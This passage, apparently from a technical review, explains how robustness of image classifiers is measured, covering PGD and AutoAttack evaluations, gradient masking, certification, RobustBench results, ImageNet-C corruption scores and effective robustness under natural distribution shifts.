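$$x_{t+1}=\text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(f(x_t),y))\big).$$

For example, an attack with $\epsilon=0.03$ and $\alpha=0.02$ might start from the three-pixel picture $(0.20,\ 0.50,\ 0.90)$. If the first gradient has the signs $(+,-,+)$, the picture becomes $(0.22,\ 0.48,\ 0.92)$. If the second has the signs $(+,-,-)$, it becomes $(0.24,\ 0.46,\ 0.90)$. The first two values are now 0.04 from where they began, more than $\epsilon$ allows, so the projection changes them to 0.23 and 0.47.

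*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses this update with a step of $0.15\,\epsilon$ and 20 steps for attacks on known networks. A pixel value can cross the whole permitted range in 14 steps, so the attack can reverse an early mistake. The search is still local, so it can get stuck at a point where every small step reduces the loss, even though the loss is higher elsewhere. Testers therefore often rerun the attack from several random starting points.

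### What a failed attack proves

A failed search proves nothing, and a defence can make the search fail without removing a single adversarial example. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Multiplying a network's scores by a constant can make PGD fail without making the network more robust. Suppose a network gives "Stop" a score of 5, "Speed Limit 45" a score of 3 and "Yield" a score of 1. Softmax converts these scores into a probability of 87% for "Stop". If all the scores are multiplied by 100, every image keeps its label, so every adversarial example still works. But the probability of "Stop" now differs from 1 by about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then also becomes zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

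Real defences have masked gradients in less obvious ways, for example by rounding the input to a few levels or adding randomness. K-winners-take-all, a defence published in 2020, keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the gradient changes abruptly as the picture changes. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Croce and colleagues got 18.50% with their standard set of attacks, then reduced it to 7.40% with more random search attempts. The RobustBench leaderboard links to an evaluation of another network with the same defence, where robust accuracy was 0.16%.

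Random search uses only the network's outputs, so it should do worse than an attack that uses the weights. When it does better, the gradients are probably unreliable. The tester usually then designs an adaptive attack, which is tailored to that defence. For instance, the tester can replace the operation causing the problem with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. According to Croce and colleagues, even designers who tried adaptive attacks on their own defences often missed weaknesses, and other researchers later broke many of those defences.

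The problem persists in newer designs such as spiking networks, whose units send pulses instead of continuous values. The pulse has no useful gradient, so attackers substitute an approximate one. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, presented in 2026, improves this approximation and the attack's step size. The new attack succeeds much more often, and the paper concludes that earlier tests had greatly overestimated these networks' robustness.

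Attackers can also make mistakes in implementing their attacks. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks* (2025) re-examines a reported break of a defence that combines predictions at several image resolutions. The attack had reduced accuracy to nearly zero, but the attackers hadn't noticed that its changes to the images were plainly visible and far larger than the limit allowed. An attack therefore counts as successful only if the tester measures the change and finds it within the limit, which is easy to check once the altered image exists.

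### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two testers may design different ones. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- **PGD with the usual loss.** This version adjusts its own step size as it goes.
- **PGD with a rescaled loss.** The loss is the gap between the correct label's score and its best rival's, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In the example above that is $(5-3)/(5-1)=0.5$, and it stays 0.5 when all scores are 100 times larger, so that trick no longer works. (The attack reduces this ratio.)
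- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
- **Square Attack.** This random search alters square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients.

The attacks run in this order, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to change the label of. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly at the start and all four attacks fail. Croce and colleagues demonstrate this on their project page with 50 CIFAR-10 pictures and only the two PGD versions. The network labelled 46 pictures correctly. The version with the usual loss made it mislabel 19 of these, leaving 27, and the version with the rescaled loss made it mislabel one more, leaving 26, or 52%, compared with 58% after an ordinary PGD attack.

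RobustBench applies the full AutoAttack to networks that other researchers submit. It normally accepts a network only if the network's gradients are not zero everywhere, it gives the same output every time for the same input, and it doesn't solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules usually just make gradients harder to use. The rules also exclude some legitimate designs, which the organisers accept to keep the test reliable. Each entry also needs a public paper and, for verification, the trained weights.

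AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on an entry, and the leaderboard then ranks that entry by the lowest accuracy known. These were the leading results in spring 2026:

| Pictures | Limit | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 2 April |
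| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 22 May |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 3 April |
| ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 22 May |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero at the $L_\infty$ limit. The 2018 network that made PGD training popular has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The leader, from a 2024 paper, scores almost 30 points higher after training on 300 million extra synthetic images, but an attacker can still fool it on about a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

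Adaptive attacks have changed the top rankings on RobustBench. One CIFAR-10 entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an adaptive attack cut this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, an entry built with the same method fell from 44.78% to 42.25% and from first place to second. Another CIFAR-10 entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when tested on adversarial examples computed on the related network from which it was built. For most other leading entries, extra attacks changed the score by a few hundredths of a point or not at all. AutoAttack thus seems accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks but less accurate for those with unusual added components.

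### From one limit to a whole curve

AutoAttack is a fixed-budget test, meaning that it asks whether some change within one limit fools the network. A minimum-norm attack searches instead for the smallest change that does. Suppose a test has five pictures. The network gets one wrong from the start, and the attack fools it on the others with changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. Accuracy at any limit is the share of pictures that need a larger change:

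| Limit | 0 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

One run of the attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget. A fixed-budget attack can produce the same curve, but the tester has to repeat it at many budgets.

The curve also makes it possible to grade the attacks themselves. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. They allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per picture, counting passes that compute outputs and passes that compute gradients. For each picture, they took the smallest successful change that any attack had found, and they built a reference curve from these. An attack's optimality is then

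$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A^*},$$

where $\rho$ is clean accuracy, $\epsilon_0$ is the limit at which the reference curve reaches zero, $A$ is the area under the attack's curve and $A^*$ the area under the reference curve. With $\rho=0.9$, $\epsilon_0=0.1$, $A=0.042$ and $A^*=0.030$, optimality is $0.048/0.060=80\%$.

No attack reached 100%. The best on CIFAR-10 scored between 92.9% and 98.4%, depending on the norm, and a different attack led for each norm. The same attack could also score very differently in different implementations. A version of PGD for the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, scored 90.9% in its designers' code but 26% in a popular library. The library started the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up its allowance before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet with the $L_2$ norm, the designers' code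 for the same attack scored only 36.2%, compared with 95.9% in another library, which used the rescaled loss by default. A defence tested with the weaker version would have looked much stronger than it was.

In July 2026 some of the same researchers turned this method into a test for defences in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026). They combined minimum-norm attacks into sets that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per picture. They chose the attacks using 17 networks and tested the sets on 13 others, with 1,000 pictures for each. Measured over the whole curve, the largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks for $L_1$, 12 for $L_2$ and 10 for $L_\infty$. At RobustBench's own $L_\infty$ limits it did so on only 5, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. The largest difference was for $L_2$ attacks on ImageNet, where the new set lowered one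 network's accuracy to 15.5% and AutoAttack lowered it to 20.3%.

When Scionis and colleagues varied the $L_2$ limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. At a limit of 0.5, one network classified 70.3% of pictures correctly and another 58.9%. Yet the second did slightly better over the whole curve of accuracy against limit, because its accuracy fell more slowly as the limit grew.

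They propose to rank networks by the area under the curve, as a share of the area for an imaginary network that is as robust on each picture as the best real one. This avoids having to choose a limit, but it counts every limit up to the largest, including some at which a person might no longer recognise the picture. A buyer who knows what attackers can do would learn more from the relevant part of the curve. The new sets contain only gradient-based attacks, so a network with masked gradients could still get a misleadingly high score. AutoAttack's random search remains useful for such networks.

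### Proofs

Leino and colleagues certify labels with Lipschitz bounds. Formal verification often uses a simpler idea, tracking the range of values each unit in the network can take.

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.3$, and two ReLU units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\ x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\ x_1-x_2).$$

The network outputs "Stop" if $h_1-h_2$ is positive. Here it is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, then $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Then $h_1$ is at least 0.6 and $h_2$ is at most 0.4, so the difference is at least 0.2 and the network still outputs "Stop".

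With a limit of 0.2, the same calculation gives $h_1\ge0.4$ and $h_2\le0.6$, so the difference could be as low as $-0.2$ and the proof fails. The label is still safe, because the true minimum is 0.2. The calculation combined the lowest $h_1$, which needs a small $x_1$, with the highest $h_2$, which needs a large $x_1$. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a deep network may get no useful bound. More exact methods split the problem into cases, such as whether each ReLU unit is on or off, but the number of cases can double with every unit. Engineers can also train the network so that the ranges from the simple calculation stay narrow, which usually lowers clean accuracy.

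Randomised smoothing doesn't require any analysis of the network's interior. It turns a network into a new classifier, which adds normally distributed noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each, and outputs the most common label. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets that label, with $p$ above one half, no change with an $L_2$ norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the new classifier's output. This is Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to a flat boundary, with an error rate of $1-p$. Moving the picture moves its whole cloud of noisy copies, and the label is safe as long as more than half of the cloud still gets it. This share falls fastest when the boundary is flat and the picture moves straight towards it, so the flat boundary is the worst case, and the distance to it is a guarantee.

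With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the guaranteed radius is $0.25\times2.33\approx0.58$. Testers cannot compute $p$ exactly, so they estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, testers can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 0.95. The certificate is therefore statistical, and it requires 100,000 runs of the network for one picture. The guarantee is also much weaker against an attacker who may change every pixel. In a 32-by-32 colour picture, an $L_2$ radius of 0.58 covers an $L_\infty$ change of only about 2.7/255, a third of the limit in RobustBench.

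More noise gives larger radii, but the network then has to recognise noisier pictures. The method also breaks RobustBench's rule against randomness. Croce and colleagues are suspicious of such designs but acknowledge an exception for defences with provable guarantees. However, their leaderboard mainly covers accuracy under attack.

### Between the proof and the attack

Just as a proof and an attack bracket the smallest harmful change to one picture, they bracket robust accuracy on a whole test set. Suppose a tester tries both on 1,000 pictures with the same permitted changes:

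| Result | Pictures |
|---|---|
| The network is wrong on the clean picture | 120 |
| The network is right, but an attack fools it | 290 |
| The attack fails, and the verifier finds no proof | 180 |
| The verifier proves the correct label safe | 410 |

Clean accuracy is 88%. Certified accuracy is 41%, because the verifier proved 410 pictures safe. Accuracy under attack is 59%, because the attack failed on those 410 pictures and on 180 undecided ones. The true robust accuracy on these pictures is therefore between 41% and 59%. If a stronger attack succeeds on 50 of the undecided pictures and a better verifier proves 70 others safe, the range narrows to between 48% and 54%. If an attack succeeded on one of the 410 proved pictures, it would reveal an error in the code of the attack or the verifier.

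In practice, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack depends on whether engineers trained the network to be certified. For one CIFAR-10 network trained this way, RobustBench lists a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64% at an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, which leaves only 0.4 percentage points uncertain. The gap was 10.8 points for Leino and colleagues' network, with a small $L_2$ limit.

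But the network with the narrow gap has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, and its certified accuracy is 41 points below the leader's 73.71% under attack. It dates from 2020, and researchers have since certified higher accuracies. The leaderboard has no certified figure for the leader, so the leader's robust accuracy could in principle be anything up to 73.71%. It is probably close to that, since many researchers have attacked networks of this type and recent attacks have barely lowered their scores. This may be enough evidence for a carmaker, but someone who expects a determined attacker with years to search has reason to prefer the lower, proved figure.

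### Attackers who don't count in pixels

These tests usually limit the attacker to changes that are small in some norm. Critics object that few real attackers work this way. For example, someone using a sticker has no reason to keep its norm small, and can't adjust every pixel in the camera's file by 3%.

Croce and colleagues reply that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient. The limits on these changes are small enough that the correct label should stay the same, so the network's answer shouldn't change either. The limits also make the test exact, so researchers can compare hundreds of defences. Training against small changes has also proved useful outside security, for example in networks that engineers later adapt to a new task. Croce and colleagues accept that a good score on their benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in use.

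Robustness to small changes is necessary against an attacker who can edit the image file, because anyone who can make large changes can also make small ones. It isn't strictly necessary against an attacker who uses stickers, which leave the background alone. A network could in principle resist all stickers and still fail against faint changes to every pixel. Small-norm tests are therefore most relevant to systems that accept uploaded files, such as a filter for banned images, and less relevant to cameras in the street.

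Tests with unforeseen attacks address part of the objection. The tester chooses a type of change that the engineers did not use in training, such as a patch, a distortion of shape or a shift in colour, and searches for its most harmful version. Snow can also be an attack if the tester places the flakes where they do the most damage. These tests show whether a defence works only against the attack its designers expected. In the experiments of Scionis and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network that ranked first for $L_\infty$ changes classified 66.7% of pictures correctly at the 8/255 limit, but only 7.8% at an $L_1$ limit of 12, which is enough to change twelve of a picture's 3,072 numbers from the lowest value to the highest.

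In tests of unforeseen attacks, the tester must decide how strong each type of change may be, but there is no common unit for comparing the size of a patch with the strength of a colour shift. The list of types is also finite, and once it is public, engineers can train models on it. The attacks are then no longer unforeseen, and the tester has to find new ones.

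## Average accuracy under common corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich judge a classifier by its average accuracy over many ordinary degradations that it did not see in training, because almost all cameras sometimes take dark, noisy or blurred pictures and few are attacked. They point to speech recognition, where researchers worry more about street noise and background chatter than about attacks, because ordinary noise is everywhere and still causes errors. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, go further, saying that most failures in use come from natural changes. This is plausible, but they give no count of failures to support it.

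### ImageNet-C and its scores

ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of ImageNet's validation pictures. It has 15 types of corruption:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image. Researchers may train on any other data, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and ask anyone who does to report it. They supply four extra types for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens.

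Let $E_f(c)$ be the share of pictures that network $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities. The corruption error and its mean over the 15 types are

$$\text{CE}_f(c)=\frac{E_f(c)}{E_{\text{AlexNet}}(c)},\qquad \text{mCE}_f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_f(c).$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. Averaged over the severities, AlexNet gets 92.3% of pictures wrong under impulse noise but only 56.5% under changed brightness. Any other network could serve as the reference, but the choice affects how much each corruption counts. With AlexNet, removing one percentage point of error lowers the corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness and 1.1 points for impulse noise, so the same improvement lowers mCE more if it is on brightness. With a reference network that got everything wrong, mCE would be the plain average error.

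A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean pictures. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative CE}_f(c)=\frac{E_f(c)-E_f(\text{clean})}{E_{\text{AlexNet}}(c)-E_{\text{AlexNet}}(\text{clean})}$$

Here $E_f(\text{clean})$ is the error on unaltered pictures. The relative mCE is the average of the relative errors over the corruptions. The example below uses a benchmark with only two corruptions, fog and brightness. The AlexNet errors are real, and networks A and B are invented. All figures are percentages, averaged over the five severities.

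| Network | Clean error | Error in fog | Error under brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 81.9 | 56.5 |
| A | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 35 | 52 | 37 |

Network A has corruption errors of $50/81.9=61.1\%$ in fog and $30/56.5=53.1\%$ under brightness, so its mCE is 57.1%. Network B's mCE is 64.5%. A's relative scores are $(50-20)/(81.9-43.5)=78.1\%$ in fog and $(30-20)/(56.5-43.5)=76.9\%$ under brightness, which average 77.5%, while B's average is 29.8%. B's accuracy falls much less under the corruptions, but A is still right more often in both conditions, so A is the better choice for a buyer who wants correct labels.

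In 2019, mCE and relative mCE also diverged in tests of real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a much deeper network, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100% to 76.7%, but relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent progress in robustness was progress in clean accuracy. Some designs did better, such as ResNeXt-50, which had almost the same clean error as ResNet-50, 22.9%, but an mCE of 68.2%. Applying a standard noise filter to the pictures first raised ResNet-50's mCE to 82.1%, probably because the filter also blurred fine detail in pictures that had no noise.

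### Labels that change from frame to frame

ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark, tests whether the label stays the same while a picture changes a little at a time. Each of its sequences has more than 30 frames, in which a picture might slide sideways by one pixel per frame or slowly grow brighter. There are ten types of change. Suppose there are $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, and let $k_i$ be the number of frames in sequence $i$ that get a different label from the frame before. The flip probability of network $f$ for a type of change $p$ is

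$$\text{FP}_f(p)=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m\,(n-1)}.$$

For noise, the tester compares each frame with the clean first frame rather than the previous frame, because each noisy frame isn't made from the one before it. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate, and averaging this over the ten perturbation types gives the mean flip rate.

ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, had a flip probability of 15.6% when the picture gradually changed in scale, or nearly five label changes in a sequence of 31 frames. Dividing this by AlexNet's 23.5% gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66%. Flip probability, like local robustness, does not depend on whether the label is correct.

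Much larger models are also unstable in this way. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. It found that the models were generally not robust to nine kinds of everyday editing, such as JPEG compression and changes in contrast.

### Training that resembles the test

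It is easy to follow the rule against training on the test corruptions and still train on images that resemble them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on images made by overlaying several altered copies of an original. None of the alterations was motion blur, but overlaying slightly shifted copies produces an image that looks blurred. Networks trained on shifts and similar geometric changes did far better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while training on colour changes didn't help.

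They then compared 512 such training schemes on CIFAR-10. For each scheme, they used a network's internal features to measure the distance between a test corruption and the most similar of 100,000 sampled alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate. A few training images similar to a corruption are enough to improve accuracy on it, because networks memorize rare examples well.

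This led them to build ImageNet-C-bar. They made 30 new corruptions, kept the 10 least like those in ImageNet-C, among them sparkles and a checkerboard, and set the severities so that an ordinary network would make about as many errors as before. The figures are plain error rates in per cent, for ResNet-50:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
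| AugMix (overlaid altered copies) | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian keeps only about one point of its nine-point gain over ordinary training, while AugMix keeps five. Five other networks, whose robustness didn't come mainly from altered training images, showed no consistent loss, so the new set isn't simply harder. The objection is therefore right about narrow methods like Patch Gaussian and only partly right about broad ones like AugMix. Results on the new set also depend on which corruptions it includes. Without two of the ten, Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrinks to 0.2 points.

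Mintun and colleagues reasonably conclude that 15 corruption types are a tiny sample of all possible ones. They recommend tuning on one set of corruptions and keeping a second, dissimilar set for the final test.

### Simulated fog and real fog

ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud pattern laid over a flat picture. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones. Kar and colleagues use the standard optical model, in which a pixel showing something at distance $d$ becomes

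$$I=R\,t+A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}.$$

$R$ is the clean pixel, $A$ is the colour of the fog and $\beta$ is its thickness. With $\beta=0.02$ per metre, 82% of the light from a sign 10 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 14% from a sign 100 metres away. Other corruptions in their set also depend on the scene's geometry, such as camera motion, which blurs near objects more than far ones. ImageNet pictures don't include distances, so Kar and colleagues estimated them with another network. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-3DCC, has 12 corruptions, and only three of them (two kinds of sensor noise and a reduced range of colours) don't use the scene's geometry.

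This fog is still simulated. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared simulation with real weather for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained the networks on clear scenes, then tested them on the 15 corruptions at medium severity and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across networks, the correlation between average scores on the simulated and the real pictures was 0.76. By type it varied widely:

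| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

A correlation of 0.35 means that simulated fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog. Simulated frost is a better guide to it. Someone choosing among networks for mixed weather can learn something from the average, but a carmaker worried about fog needs photographs of fog. A correlation also says nothing about how large the loss will be. (For sketches and other changes of style, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found ImageNet-C less informative than synthetic sets assembled by its own method.)

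### Comparing networks on the same terms

Researchers don't all compute the scores in the same way. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023, since revised to cover work up to 2024) collects published ImageNet-C results for 25 methods on ResNet-50. Eighteen have an mCE, 10 have a plain error rate, and only 3 have both. AFA, a training method and one of those 3, is listed with an error of 46.2% and an mCE of 68%. AlexNet's average error is 78.9%, so an error of 46.2% should give an mCE of about 59%. An accuracy of 46.2% would give 68%, so the listed error is probably an accuracy.

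Papers still differ in how they report robustness to corruptions. *Later Is Better* (2026) reports accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC at the highest severity only, on 5,000 images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) averages mCE over four corrupted sets.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues compared 24 networks trained only on ImageNet and 23 also trained on larger datasets. They tested them on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNet-P, using AlexNet as the reference throughout. Among the networks trained only on ImageNet, the vision transformer MViTv2-L had the lowest mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C, at 41.9%. Another transformer, VOLO-D5, had a similar mCE of 42.9%, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was more than twice AlexNet's.

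They conclude that robustness need not grow with the size of the model or of its training data. Up to about 100 million weights, mCE fell steadily as networks grew, and beyond that they saw very small gains. Their own figures are more mixed than this suggests. These four families trained first on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet:

| Family | Weights, in millions | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
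| ConvNeXt | 89 → 198 | 47.1 → 47.1 |
| Swin | 88 → 197 | 44.7 → 41.7 |
| BEiTv2 | 87 → 304 | 37.5 → 28.6 |
| ViT | 87 → 304 | 61.8 → 39.7 |

Increasing model size greatly improved ViT's robustness but did not improve ConvNeXt's. More data also had uneven effects. Replacing ImageNet-21k with about two billion web images lowered the smaller ViT's mCE to 50.3%. A large ViT trained on the web images had an mCE of 48.3%, worse than the 39.7% in the table, although the two large networks also used slightly different patch sizes. Larger models and more data can therefore improve corruption robustness, but they do not always do so.

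How a network learns can matter more than its size. A network with 26 million weights, trained to imitate a larger one, reached 52.8%, while a related network with 937 million weights, trained in the usual way, reached 58.9%. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) similarly reports that networks that learned from versions of DINOv2, a large model, using only 1.2 million pictures made slightly fewer errors on ImageNet-C than DINOv2 networks of the same size trained on 142 million.

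The lowest published ImageNet-C score as of late 2026 appears to be 19.6, from *DINOv3* (2025), a seven-billion-weight model trained on unlabelled images. If that score is a plain error rate rather than an mCE, it corresponds to an mCE of about 25%, still below the survey's best of 28.6%. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since in the same comparison another seven-billion-weight model scored 31.2 and one with 18 billion scored 33.0. It is also uncertain whether such models cope with unfamiliar corruptions, because web images already contain most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C*.

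### Fifteen equal shares

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness with corruptions weighted by roughly how often they occur, but their score weights all 15 types equally. Drenkow and colleagues criticized the field in general for this. The three kinds of noise make up a fifth of the score, even if noise is rare in a given camera's images, and a remedy for one kind is likely to help with all three. Corruptions outside the 15 types don't affect the score. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) found two corruptions, called border and obstruction, that robustness to ImageNet-C doesn't cover. The average can also hide a large loss of accuracy on one corruption, such as fog in Ford and colleagues' experiment.

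Equal weights are defensible because no set of corruption frequencies would be right for every camera and climate, and fixed weights prevent researchers from choosing ones that favour their own network. Anyone who knows the local weather can still reweight the separate corruption errors. No reweighting would put ResNet-18 ahead of ResNet-50, which does better on all 15 corruptions. But SqueezeNet, a very small network, has an mCE of 104.4%, worse than AlexNet's, and still makes fewer errors in fog, under changed brightness and under changed contrast. It should therefore rank above AlexNet for a camera that mostly faces those three conditions.

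A tester can also avoid weighting the corruptions by scoring each network only on the corruption it handles worst. Agnihotri and colleagues tried this and found that the worst score tracked performance in real weather slightly more closely than the average did.

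## Accuracy on naturally collected data

A network that copes with simulated snow may still fail on unmodified photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that every test must include such photographs, because scenes, objects and lighting vary in ways that no formula describes. They call a shift synthetic if testers made it by altering existing pictures, and natural if the pictures are unmodified. Like Hendrycks and Dietterich, they found that much of the apparent progress in robustness came from higher clean accuracy, so they measure the two separately.

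### Robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts

Suppose network A's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary test images to 75% on newly collected ones, and network B's falls from 90% to 76%. A ranking by accuracy on the new images puts B ahead by one point, but B lost 14 points and A lost only 5. B leads because it started higher, so a researcher looking for ways to withstand the shift would learn more from A.

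Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network with ordinary networks of the same clean accuracy. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be the clean accuracy of network $f$, $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted pictures, and $\beta(x)$ the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary network with clean accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected figure:

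$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

To find $\beta$, they plot the two accuracies of many standard networks (those trained only on ImageNet, without any robustness technique). They first convert each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then fit a straight line. On this scale the step from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is longer (0.75) than the step from 50% to 60% (0.41). The points lie closer to a line on this scale than as raw percentages.

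Suppose the fitted line for some shift is $\text{logit}\,\beta(x)=0.9\,\text{logit}(x)-0.5$, and an invented network scores 75% on clean pictures and 65% on shifted ones.

1. The logit of 0.75 is 1.10.
2. The line gives $0.9\times1.10-0.5=0.49$.
3. A logit of 0.49 corresponds to an accuracy of 62%.

The network's effective robustness is $65-62=3$ points. On the same line, an ordinary network with 80% clean accuracy would score 67.9% on the shifted pictures, and one with 90% would score 81.4%. So the network that fell from 80% to 75% scored 7.1 points higher than expected, and the one that fell from 90% to 76% scored 5.4 points lower.

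A network can gain effective robustness by getting worse at everything, as long as its clean accuracy falls fast enough. Relative robustness guards against this by comparing a modified network $f'$ with the network $f$ from which engineers derived it:

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f)$$

If the hypothetical network was made by modifying an ordinary one with 80% clean accuracy, its relative robustness is $65-67.9=-2.9$ points. The change added 3 points of effective robustness, but the original network would serve a user with shifted images better. Taori and colleagues call a technique useful only if both figures are positive.

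### 204 networks and seven natural shifts

They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. By their count, 78 were standard, 86 used a technique meant to increase robustness, and 30 had far more training data than ImageNet provides. (These add up to 194, ten short of the total.) The seven natural shifts fall into three groups:

- **Dataset shifts.** ImageNetV2 is a new test set whose makers repeated the procedure behind the original. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. The other two sets consist of single frames from the video collections ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.
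- **Consistency shifts.** These use the same two video collections, but a network gets credit only if it labels a frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly.
- **An adversarially filtered shift.** ImageNet-A contains web photographs that a ResNet-50 had got wrong.

On the four dataset shifts, clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well. The fitted line's $r^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy among standard networks that it explains, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so a perfectly robust classifier should show no drop in accuracy from the first to the second, but all the standard networks did.

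Hardly any technique lifted a network clearly above the line. Among the more accurate networks, the main exceptions had been trained on much more data, and their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 classes was 2.1 points above the line, some trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it, and one trained with 300 million pictures from Google was 1.1 points above it, with a drop of 7.5 points instead of 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million pictures was 0.23 points below the line. When Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change, so the variety of the training pictures seems to matter more than the number of similar ones.

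On ImageNet-A, networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to 0.5%, the accuracy of random guessing among its 200 classes. For more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Removing every image that one network classifies correctly makes a test that is very hard for that network and weaker ones, but accuracy rises quickly among better networks.

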